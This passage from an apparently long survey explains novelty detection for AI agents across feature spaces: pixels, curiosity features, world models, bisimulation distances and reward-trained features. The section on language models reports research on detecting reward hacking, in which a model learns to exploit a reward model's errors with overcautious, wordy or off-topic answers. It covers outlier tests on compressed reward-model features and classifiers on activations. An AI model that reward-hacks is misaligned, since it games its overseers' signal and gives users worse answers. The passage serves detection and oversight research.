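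The researchers' labelling may also make the detectors look more accurate than they are. They introduced each anomaly partway through an episode and compared the scores before and after that moment, but many scores drift during an episode even when nothing goes wrong. When Mittag and colleagues applied such before-and-after labels to entirely clean episodes, eight of their fifteen detectors appeared to find an anomaly. They did not test DEEDEE, so the size of the effect on its results is unknown.

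All of DEEDEE's tests used short lists of physical quantities, such as a cart's position and a pole's angle, rather than camera images. Aljaafari and colleagues warn that averaging over sensors could dilute a change that shows up in only a few of them. With one forest per pixel, a vase that covers 1% of the picture would contribute 1% of the average.

### The four changes in raw space

The main argument for using raw observations is that they can include things nobody thought of in advance. The vase appears in the camera image even if the designer never considered vases, so a detector that works on the image might react to it. But what raw observations include still depends on the choice of sensors. If the robot observes only its position, its battery charge and the grams of dirt in its bin, its observations leave out the vase.

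Suppose the cleaning robot has a camera. No one has run this experiment, but the results above suggest roughly what each detector would do.

| Change | Density | Reconstruction error | Prediction error | Window averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | Probably an alarm, if the colour is new | Probably an alarm | Silent, if the model has learned that walls keep their colour | Alarm |
| Dimmer light | Either way; flatter contrast can look extra ordinary | Uncertain | Mostly silent | Alarm |
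| More dirt than ever before | Probably an alarm | Uncertain; the network may extrapolate | Alarm if the dirt clears more slowly than usual | Alarm |
| Vase on the route | Weak response | Weak response | Silent until the robot touches it | Very weak response |

Dirt is the easiest reward-relevant change to detect, because it covers much of the floor and adds fine detail. In tests by Viviers and colleagues, Glow detected noise perfectly and simulated splashes with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.89. Paint and lamps also affect large areas, so most of the columns do not separate them from dirt. Prediction error responds least to these two nuisance shifts, but it does not respond to the vase either, because all three stay the same from one frame to the next.

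If the designers lowered the threshold enough for the vase to set off an alarm, the robot would also call for help whenever someone in the office moved a chair or left a coat on a desk, because those events also change a few hundred pixels.

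## Measuring novelty in general-purpose learned features

When novelty is measured in camera pixels, a vase is no more novel than a coat of the same size. To tell them apart, an engineer can measure novelty in general-purpose features, which a network learns from tasks such as reconstructing its input, inferring the robot's last action or matching photographs. These features do not depend on the designed reward, so they cannot inherit its omissions. They depend instead on the training task, and information that does not help reduce the training error may be lost.

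### What each training task keeps

The simplest case is a network with fixed random weights. Its layers mix and compress the pixels, losing some information at random but usually keeping broad properties such as wall colour. In random network distillation, a second network learns to reproduce the random network's outputs on familiar inputs, and its error on a new input is the novelty score.

An autoencoder's compressed features keep whatever most reduces the total error in the rebuilt image, so wall colour takes priority over small objects. If a vase covers 1% of the picture, leaving it out adds little to that error.

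Self-supervised methods learn from relations between images. In contrastive training, for example, a network learns to pick the true next frame from a group of frames. When Ermolov and Sebe (2020) tried this on the video game Montezuma's Revenge in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, the network's features mostly captured repeating animations, which are useful for identifying a frame but don't matter for exploring. Their own method gives frames close in time similar features, so random flicker averages out and slower changes remain.

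Pretrained vision networks such as DINO learn from large collections of photographs. They are trained to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph, including recoloured copies, so their features may depend less on colour and brightness. The collections also contain many vases, so a vase could have distinct features even if no training office contained one.

A world model predicts an agent's next observation from its history and action, usually in a compressed latent space. It keeps information that helps prediction, and many world models also reconstruct the image, which preserves its appearance. *Foresight* (2026) explains that V-JEPA predicts hidden parts of a video in latent space without reconstructing pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable detail.

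### The curiosity experiments

Much of the early evidence on these spaces comes from research on curiosity, where novelty serves as a reward instead of an alarm. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two physics simulations, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. A network f predicted the features φ of the next observation, and in most of the experiments the agent's only reward was the squared error:

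r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

As f improves, familiar events stop paying, so the agent has to look for new ones. The researchers wanted features that are compact (few dimensions and little irrelevant detail), sufficient (containing everything important) and stable (not changing during training). They rated four kinds:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
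| Random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Action-predicting (inverse dynamics) | Yes | Maybe | No |

The autoencoder's "yes" for sufficiency is generous, since its representation may omit a small vase. Stability matters less for an alarm, because engineers can freeze the network before deployment.

The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents, so their results show how well novelty in each feature space coincided with the designed reward. Pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Autoencoder features did no better than random or action-predicting ones. Agents with action-predicting features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Action-predicting features beat random ones in 55% of the games.

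That is a small advantage for the trained features, and Burda and colleagues suggest that the games may be less visually complex than people think. They also point out that game designers tend to reward players for finding new things, whereas offices are not designed that way.

Random features and action-predicting features differed more clearly in a test on Mario. Agents first explored a level with daytime colours. This helped agents using either kind of feature on another daytime level, but helped only those using action-predicting features on a level with night colours. Random features seem to change with the colour scheme much as pixels do.

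### What the agent cannot control

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had introduced action-predicting features a year earlier. One network, φ, encodes two successive observations, and another, g, guesses the action that the agent took between them:

â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

Training adjusts both networks to better predict the agent's action. Leaves in the wind move the same way whatever the agent does, so encoding them in φ does not improve the prediction. In one test, white noise replaced 40% of the agent's view of a 3D maze. An agent using action-predicting features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the maze without the noise.

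This protection covers only noise that the agent does not influence. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both random and action-predicting features. The cleaning robot's brush could cause similar trouble by throwing up dust.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it. Their training task ensures only that the features cover what the agent controls. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) shows this with a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The paddle's movement reveals the action, so the features need not include the fruit. A decoder could not locate the fruit accurately from these features, and agents that used them learned more slowly and scored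 lower. By the same logic, a self-driving car's features might omit the colour of a traffic light.

Training the features to also predict the immediate reward does not fix this. The paper proves it with two states that give the same reward now but lead to different rewards after the same action. Similarly, the reward in the fruit game is zero until the fruit lands, wherever it is falling.

Unlike the fruit, the vase can be moved by the robot, which could knock it over, but this never happened in training. The robot did learn to tell which way it had turned from how edges slide across its camera image. A vase and a wastepaper basket both have such edges, so the network doesn't have to distinguish the two objects, or the colour of the walls, to detect a turn. The training that prevents a false alarm for the paint can therefore also cause the robot to miss a change to the vase.

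Sometimes the training signal is weak. Ermolov and Sebe found that in Montezuma's Revenge, a network trained this way guessed the action correctly about 15% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and gave similar features to several places that were far apart.

The 2021 paper also proves that maximizing I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), the information that the current features and action give about the next features, produces features that are sufficient for every reward function. These features must capture everything predictable, including the fruit, the lamps and the paint, and can drop only things like independent random noise. The researchers conjecture that no representation that captures less can be sufficient for every reward. The proof assumes that the training data cover every state, but data from offices without vases do not.

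### A world model with a built-in threshold

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton et al., 2025) presents a detector built on the world model DreamerV2. At each step, the model has a summary h_t of the past and a new image x_t. It computes a probability distribution over latent states z_t without the image, p(z_t|h_t), and another with it, p(z_t|h_t,x_t). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so it measures how much the image changes the model's distribution over latent states.

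Setting a threshold for surprise by hand takes some idea of the novelties to come. The researchers instead compare the surprise with two other divergences, for which they replace the history with an empty one, h_0. In familiar situations, they expect that

KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_t)] ≤ KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_0)] − KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]

and the detector raises an alarm when this fails. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory. Suppose that in a familiar corridor the surprise is 1 and the other two divergences are 20 and 5. Then 1 is less than 15, and there is no alarm. In a strange room, the surprise might rise to 12, and the image might mean little without the history, so that the other two are 20 and 14. Since 12 is more than 6, the detector raises an alarm.

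The inequality can also fail when nothing is novel. The researchers acknowledge that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the bound is a useful approximation rather than a guarantee.

They compared the KL detector with two others, which they tuned for each environment. The observation-based PP-MARE has the model make predictions with and without the current image, turns both into pictures, and compares their pixels. The ensemble-based RIQN compares each observation with the forecasts of five models. In unchanged environments, the KL detector's false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.01, while RIQN's averaged 0.31 on Atari games and 0.28 on simulated bodies.

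The KL surprise also had the highest or joint-highest AUROC on all twelve altered Atari games. RIQN was better at detecting weak camera noise on all four simulated bodies, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.57 on a walking figure, for instance. These AUROCs use only the left-hand side of the inequality, so they don't test the built-in threshold, but the detection delays do. After the agent in the game Boxing lost the use of an arm, the KL detector took an average of 53 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 23 for PP-MARE and 348 for RIQN.

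### Black cars and frozen cars

Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test whether their detector separates harmless visual changes from changed dynamics, but their novelties include both kinds.

| Environment | Changed appearance | AUROC | Changed dynamics | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars turn black | at least 0.99 | All cars stop moving | 0.985 |
| Boxing | Both boxers look the same | at least 0.99 | The agent loses the use of an arm | 0.708 |
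| Quadruped | Strong camera noise | at least 0.99 | Much more damping in the joints | 0.507 |
| Walker | Strong camera noise | 0.911 | Much more friction | at least 0.99 |

The results suggest that it does not. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the colour of the cars has no effect on the rules. The detector raised an alarm almost immediately for both black cars and frozen cars. With a different, transformer-based world model, black cars had a higher AUROC than frozen cars (0.876 against 0.681). In Boxing and Quadruped, changes of appearance were much easier to detect than physical changes, and only Walker showed the opposite.

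All these figures compare changed episodes with unchanged ones. A fair test would count frozen cars as positives and black cars as negatives, but the researchers report no such figure. Their false-alarm rates are not a substitute, because they come from environments where nothing had changed.

The detector cannot determine whether the agent is coping with black cars, although an alarm may be justified if the agent no longer recognizes them. The researchers found that surprise was only weakly related to how uncertain the agent's policy was about its next action.

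The detector also flags unchanged places that the agent has explored little. In a grid world, an agent learned to walk through a door from left to right. The researchers then disabled its goal and counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. The detector mostly flagged the unfamiliar view through the open door, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 when the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the door.

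Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, gave a newer model, DreamerV3, measurements of a simulated body instead of images. Surprise at single steps was too weak and noisy to trigger an alarm reliably, so Yang applied Page's cumulative sum to the model's prediction loss. This detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before that. Because the model receives no images, the detector cannot react to irrelevant changes such as new paint, but it also cannot detect objects that may matter to the reward, such as a vase.

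Another option is to remove new objects from the image. According to *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), unfamiliar objects that are irrelevant to the task distort a world model's predictions. The proposed remedy uses GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images, to quickly identify these objects, and then paints them out. This may help a robot arm continue its task, but a cleaning robot might paint out the vase and drive into it.

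### A side-by-side test on batches of images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared representations by applying the same statistical tests to each. The tests check whether a batch of new images follows the same distribution as familiar ones, so they would suit a robot that reviews a day's images better than one that must stop within a second. The researchers altered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of a class.

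With 1,000 new images and a separate test for each feature, raw pixels revealed 54% of the shifts. Principal components, random projections and autoencoder features revealed between 54% and 56%, and the output probabilities of a trained classifier revealed 70%. With a single test on all features together, an autoencoder with random weights revealed the most shifts, at 61%. A trained one revealed 59%, raw pixels 55%, and the classifier's outputs 50%. The best representation therefore depends partly on the test used.

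The tests also detected harmless shifts. The researchers split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, using half of a full rotation for training and the other half for testing. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently.

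To identify harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting correct labels for the new images that look least like the old ones, then checking whether the classifier gets those images wrong. This required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. It works because the labels add information about what matters that none of the representations contained.

### Pretrained vision features on robots

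Vision networks are much better now, and researchers use them to monitor real robots. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trained a world model on the latent space of NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos Tokenizer. It detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

A detector that uses pretrained features can have a high detection rate and still raise needless alarms, because those features also respond to harmless changes. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) measured how far the features of robot policies moved when clutter appeared but the simulated state stayed the same. A compact version of the DINOv2 features still moved, though less than the standard version in four of five settings. *ActProbe* (2026) finds that a policy's internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour,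 so it monitors only the policy's actions.

These features can also miss changes that matter. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a detector measured distances between features from a network fine-tuned with the DINO method. It flagged a hand that briefly blocked the view of a robot reaching for a door handle, but missed a collision between the gripper and the handle.

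*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of telling harmless changes from relevant ones. Two robot arms folded towels and put cups on a rack under four conditions, of which only the last should trigger an alarm: no change, lasting clutter outside the arms' path, an obstruction that soon disappeared, and an obstruction that stayed in the path.

| Detector | False alarms, no change | False alarms, clutter elsewhere | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions caught |
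|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of whole-image features | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| DINOv3 features of image patches | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
| Random network distillation with actions | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

Whole-image features reacted to almost any visible change. DINOv3 features mostly ignored the clutter but reacted to nearly every hand that entered and left the image. Random network distillation raised few alarms of any kind, which largely explains its low number of false alarms.

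PATCH also uses DINOv3 features, but it counts only changes in the corridor through which the arm is about to move. With that restriction alone, the false-alarm rate for brief obstructions was 91%. Predicting how the features should change as the arm moves reduced the rate to 31%, and filtering out the arm's own motion and waiting for a change to persist reduced it further to 7%. At the prediction stage, DINOv3 features caught 94% of lasting obstructions, compared with 84% for features from ResNet, an older network.

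The test suits those rules because Zhou and colleagues labelled clutter outside the corridor as harmless. The rules would still help the cleaning robot, since a vase on its route stays in the corridor until the robot arrives, and the designers would not have to anticipate vases. But the detector would also stop the robot for an empty cardboard box, and it would not flag a meeting beside the route that the noise disturbs.

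## Measuring novelty in features trained on the reward

PATCH ignored clutter outside the robot arms' path because its designers wrote a rule about paths. Whoever writes such a rule must know the task well enough to say in advance which changes are harmless. A designed reward already contains much of that knowledge. A network that learns its features by predicting reward must encode dirt to predict well, but encoding wall colour doesn't improve its predictions. A detector built on those features should therefore ignore new paint without a rule about paint.

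### Novelty in the same space as value

The argument, like the curiosity experiments, comes from research on exploration. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a diner, Alice, who measures a restaurant's novelty by geographical distance. This measure would lead her to a Chinese restaurant in a far suburb, although she has already eaten at many Chinese restaurants.

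Something similar had happened to an agent playing the video game Q*bert. The second level has the same aim and structure as the first, but different colours. The agent's novelty measure, which relied on an autoencoder, was sensitive to colour and treated the whole level as new. The agent scored lower than one that simply took occasional random actions.

Sasikumar blames the use of two unrelated representations, one for estimating value (the total future reward an agent can expect) and another for estimating novelty. If certain features determine a state's value, then two states should count as different only if they differ in those features. The proposed algorithm therefore computes novelty from the features that the agent already uses for value. It estimates how common each feature's current setting has been and multiplies the results:

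ρ(φ) = product over all features i of (N(φ_i) + ½) / (t + 1)

Here t is the number of states seen so far, and N(φ_i) is the number of them in which feature i had the value φ_i. Suppose the cleaning robot describes a room only by whether there is dirt at the door, under the desk and by the window, so wall colour does not affect the calculation. It has seen three rooms, all with dirt only under the desk. A room with dirt under the desk and at the door gets 7/8 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.096. A room with dirt at the door and the window but none under the desk gets (1/8)³, or about 0.002, so it counts as far more novel.

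The resulting agent came close to the best scores of the time on several games where exploration is hard, including Montezuma's Revenge. This supports measuring novelty in features, but it is weaker evidence for training those features on reward, because they were a hand-made set for Atari games in general. Sasikumar left learned features to future work.

### A distance built from rewards

As the fruit game showed, predicting the immediate reward is not enough. The bisimulation distance also takes later rewards into account. It adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the states that come next:

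d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ W(P_i, P_j; d)

P_i is the probability distribution over the states that follow s_i, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It measures that distance with d itself, so the definition is recursive. If each state has only one possible successor, W is simply the distance between the two successors. (The original definition also weights the two terms and takes the largest result over all actions. The version here follows the agent's own behaviour.)

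Suppose the robot removes 10 grams of dirt a minute, earns 10 points for it, and cleans the same way in every room. Let γ be 0.9 and ignore the small time penalty.

Two rooms have 20 grams of dirt each, but one has white walls and the other has green. In either room, the robot earns 10 points in the first minute, 10 in the second, and nothing after that, because the room is clean. The distance between the two clean rooms has to satisfy d = 0 + 0.9d, so it is 0, and the distance between the original rooms is 0 as well.

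Now compare a room with 20 grams and a room with 10. In the first minute, the robot earns 10 points in each, so the immediate rewards do not differ. In the second, it earns 10 points in one room and none in the other. The distance is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same calculation gives the other distances:

| Pair of rooms | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|
| 20 grams with white walls, 20 grams with green walls | 0 |
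| 20 grams, 10 grams | 9 |
| 50 grams, no dirt | 41 |
| 2 kilograms, 50 grams | 59 |

A detector could score each room by its distance to the nearest training room. The green room scores 0. The room with two kilograms of dirt scores 59, although no two training rooms are more than 41 apart. Because the formula uses the absolute difference in reward, it also registers changes that raise the reward, which the cost-based detector of Farid and colleagues would miss. It even gives a sensible answer for the lamps, since dim light adds distance only if it makes the robot miss dirt. (The vase would add almost nothing, since the designed reward does not mention it.)

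### Training an encoder to match the distance

The robot cannot calculate this distance for a room it has just entered, because that requires knowing future rewards. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a network to estimate the distance from images, a method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC).

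At each training step, DBC draws pairs of past observations from memory. An encoder φ turns each pair into two lists of features, z_i and z_j. A second network predicts the next features for each observation as a bell curve, P̂. The encoder then changes so as to reduce

J(φ) = (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j))²

The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The other two terms estimate the bisimulation distance using W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell curves. If training succeeds, the ordinary distance between two lists of features approximates the bisimulation distance between the states. The agent learns its policy at the same time, and the loss used to learn values also trains the encoder.

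Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated bodies that had to walk, run or spin an object. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally scored best. When natural videos played behind the bodies, DBC did substantially better than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive training. An agent trained with drifting coloured circles in the background could also perform when the background was a video it had never seen.

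In a driving simulator, the agent earned reward for progress along a highway and lost reward for collisions and steering. DBC succeeded in 24% of episodes. DeepMDP, a related method without the bisimulation loss, succeeded in 17%, and an agent that learned directly from pixels succeeded in 12%. DBC also drove further, averaging 179 metres against 107 for DeepMDP and 123 for the pixel agent, but its crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's. DBC's features placed scenes with an obstacle on the right close together, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck.

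### What removes the distractions

These results were promising in 2020, but DBC consistently did worst in a later comparison. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods that learn such distances with DeepMDP and with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 34 tasks and 370 combinations of task and distraction. DeepMDP and SAC, which learn no distance, were strong competitors. The grey-scale background videos common in earlier papers were little harder than plain backgrounds, so good scores on them were weak evidence that a method filters out distractions.

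Scores also measure filtering only indirectly, since an agent can succeed with features full of irrelevant detail. Luo and colleagues therefore measured it directly with a denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average feature distance between two observations of the same task situation with different distractions. Neg is the average distance between two randomly chosen observations. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 4, the factor is 3/5, or 0.6. The factor is 1 when the features filter out distractions perfectly, and 0 when a new distraction moves the features as much as switching to another random situation does. The factor is close to what a detector's designer wants to know, although the random observations come from ordinary operation and need not include anything novel.

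To find out what produced the filtering, the researchers trained separate encoders, each on a single loss, using data from the same kind of agent. The distance losses removed some of the noise. Self-prediction, in which the features only have to predict the next features, removed more. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally didn't help, and adding reward prediction helped little.

Layer normalization, which rescales each list of features to a standard average and spread, also mattered more than learning a distance. In a hard task, turning an object with a simulated finger, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR, the best method that learns a distance, scored 885 on that task without layer normalization, and much of its success came from self-prediction.

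So the better methods do filter distractions, but the learned distance is not the main reason. This may be because they only approximate the exact distance, which is taken over all actions and which irrelevant noise does not affect at all. The usual approximations depend on the agent's current policy, so if the robot cleaned differently in green rooms, green and white rooms would no longer be at distance zero. Errors in the predicted next states make the approximation worse.

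Reward may still be necessary, however. The tests of single losses used random noise that changed at every step. Training on prediction can make features drop such noise, but it doesn't push them to drop predictable details such as green paint.

Paint is difficult for these methods for another reason. All seven struggled when they were trained with a single fixed background image and tested with a different one. Moving videos gave them more variety to learn from. A robot trained only between white walls is like the agents trained with the fixed image. The bisimulation distance between white and green rooms is zero in theory, but nothing in the robot's training has taught the encoder that. The designers would probably have to anticipate a change of paint and vary the wall colour during training.

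A more recent method, from *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), keeps the aim of bisimulation but drops the learned distance. It trains the features to predict the reward, and to predict the next features as well as the agent's whole history would. An extra network, the adversary, receives the whole history and is trained to make better predictions than the features allow. When it succeeds, the features have lost useful information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it.

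A complete copy of the history would pass both tests, so neither forces the encoder to remove distractions. A bottleneck encourages the encoder to remove them by limiting how much information its features can carry. The encoder scales the features to a fixed length and adds a fixed amount of noise.

The method, VIBES, averaged 701 points on six tasks with moving backgrounds, changing body colours and a shifting camera. DBC averaged 68, and DreamerV3, a world model that reconstructs images, averaged 277. Without the adversary, VIBES reached 606, but a version that reconstructed images instead reached 417. The largest gain came in a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930, and the best competing method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many other methods concentrate on things the agent can move, and it can't move the target. Features trained to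 predict actions left out falling fruit for the same reason, and training on reward appears to fix that.

The most useful result for novelty detection comes from two robot-arm tasks set in front of photographs of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, the researchers found the five images from other episodes with the most similar features. In the cube-lifting task, 8.0% of these neighbours had the same background as the original image when VIBES features were used, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3. Features that ignored the background would give about 1.1%, so VIBES removed most of the background's influence but not all. DreamerV3 performed the tasks about equally well, though with three times as many learned parameters, so success did not depend on filtering out the background. Filtering probably does matter for a distance-based novelty detector, because a new room could produce a large change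 in DreamerV3's features even if the cube and gripper were in familiar positions.

### Saliency and steering errors

None of these experiments involved an alarm. *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2020) describes a detector built on features from a driving task, predicting a steering angle from a camera image. The task had no reward, but the principle is similar because the features come from learning what matters for the task.

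The detector takes two inputs from the steering network. One is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the prediction, such as the edge of a lane. The other is a list of ten numbers from the network's last hidden layer. A second network combines them to predict how far the steering angle will be from the correct one:

n(x) = |y − p(x)|

Here p(x) is the predicted angle and y is the correct one, which is known only during training. The predicted error is the novelty score, and the alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on training images. The second network also trains on images with small, deliberately misleading changes, so that its training data include examples of large errors. This detector can respond before the car acts, instead of waiting for low rewards to accumulate.

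Chen and colleagues used two datasets of real driving and one from a model car indoors. Their detector did as well as autoencoder-based ones at recognising images from a dataset other than the one it had trained on, and better at detecting changes that made the steering less accurate. When they brightened images as strong sunlight might, the steering error and their detector's novelty score both rose, but the autoencoders' scores did not reflect the change. Their detector also caught deliberately misleading changes, some invisible to the eye, which the autoencoders largely confused with ordinary images.

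These are the right kind of positive cases because the brightness affected the driving. However, the tests lack harmless changes. The comparison between datasets counted every image from another dataset as novel, so a detector that correctly did not flag an unfamiliar road the car could handle would have scored a miss.

### Reward-hacked answers as outliers

The strongest evidence for reward-trained features comes from language models. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, using people's judgments of which answer is better, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. After a while, the ratings often keep rising as the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This problem, called reward hacking, is difficult for a detector because the designed reward is high in the very cases where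 it no longer reflects the intended one.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for hacked answers in the features of a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each answer into a short list of features, S, and training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information that the features give about people's preference, Y. The second is the information they keep about the answers, X, beyond what the preference explains. A larger β removes more of this extra information. This is meant to discard details such as length, since reward models often score longer answers higher even when they are no better.

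For comparison, the researchers use answers that the language model gave before the reward training began. They calculate the average μ of these answers' features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The novelty of a new answer with features s is its Mahalanobis distance from that average:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where ordinary answers vary little. Suppose there are two independent features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. One answer is 2 units from the average in the first feature, so D² = (2/1)² = 4. Another is 0.5 units from the average in the second feature, so D² = (0.5/0.1)² = 25. If ordinary answers follow a bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer is at least this far from the average. With two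 features, this probability is e^(−D²/2), or about 14% for the first answer and 0.0004% for the second. The detector flags answers below 1%, so it flags only the second. Straight-line distance would rank the first as more unusual.

Miao and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from AlpacaFarm, Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless, and extended them to fifteen datasets in all. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was overcautious, missed the question, or was wordy or repetitive. Hacked answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained model's other answers, which stayed close to the original ones. The evidence is mainly plots in which the two groups form separate clusters. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply as the outliers appeared.

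This comparison is fairer than most because both groups come from a model that has changed, but only one group has become worse. In a test on Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm, Euclidean distance and the angle between feature vectors did not separate the groups, so the correction for ordinary variation seems essential.

Subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward during training can also prevent hacking. On Anthropic-Harmless, GPT-4 preferred Llama2-7B's answers after training with this penalty 39% of the time and its answers after training without it 16% of the time. The rest were ties. These preferences are better evidence than the fall in flagged answers, because penalizing distance reduces the number of distant answers whether or not they are bad.

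The effect does not appear to carry over to ordinary reward models. In a standard model trained without the compression, answers were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. Miao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's compressed features. Training on preferences is therefore not enough to produce it. The likely reason is that a standard reward model keeps many features that have little to do with preference, and variation in them can hide a relevant change. The comparison rests on two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which preserve neighbourhoods better than long distances, so it is weaker evidence than a count of errors on the original features would be.

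The detector may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers, despite its 1% threshold. To make the bell-curve assumption hold, the researchers remove the most extreme ordinary answers before estimating the average and covariance, which can make the remaining range too narrow. GPT-4 looked for known kinds of hacking, so the labels provide little evidence about kinds that nobody had described.

### Reading the language model's own activations

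One can also look for reward hacking inside the language model that writes the answers. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned versions of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. They recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, and used sparse autoencoders to turn them into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart, and averaged its output over the words and layers to get the probability that an answer is a hack.

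The researchers tested the classifier on models it had not seen, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They treated GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as correct and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that the classifier flagged. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal tended to appear early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so how much warning it gives depends on the model.

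This is a supervised classifier, not a novelty detector. Its training labels recorded which version of the model produced an activation, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so it may partly detect the fine-tuned model's style. It also needs examples of hacking and may miss kinds that those examples don't include. Miao and colleagues' outlier test needs only ordinary answers, so it could catch an uncatalogued hack, provided the hack changes something that the reward model learned to encode from the preference data.

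## What reward-trained features throw away

A detector built on reward-trained features can ignore green paint because paint does not help predict the designed reward, but it can ignore the vase for the same reason. Dietterich notes in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) that supervised deep learning produces only the features a network needs to tell its known classes apart. A network that learns to predict reward likewise needs only the features that tell high rewards from low ones.

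### How training loses a feature

Suppose a very simple network predicts the cleaning robot's reward r from the grams of dirt d and a number v, which is 1 if there is a vase and 0 otherwise:

r̂ = w_d d + w_v v

Training adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared error (r̂ − r)². The slope of this error with respect to w_v is 2(r̂ − r)v, which is zero whenever v is zero. No training room contained a vase, so reducing the error never changes w_v. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.01% of w_v, less than 0.005% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

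Reward-trained features also discard chairs, for a different reason. Some training rooms had chairs and others didn't, but chairs had no effect on the reward. Any weight on chairs would make the predictions worse, so minimizing the prediction error pushes that weight to zero.

Real networks receive a camera image, with no separate input for vases. Training has tuned their edge and texture detectors to find dirt, but a vase happens to activate some of them too. The resulting features might resemble those of a slightly dirtier room.

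*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for networks that compress their inputs as far as the task allows. If all the training data come from one domain, such as the offices of a single company, the features keep no information about properties that only distinguish one domain from another. The paper acknowledges that real networks may not compress this far, but argues that detection is also unreliable when a little of the information survives. The theorem is less informative about the vase, because a property that never varies in training shares no information with any features, regardless of the network. Finding out how a network responds to its first vase therefore requires an experiment.

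### Dogs among the cats

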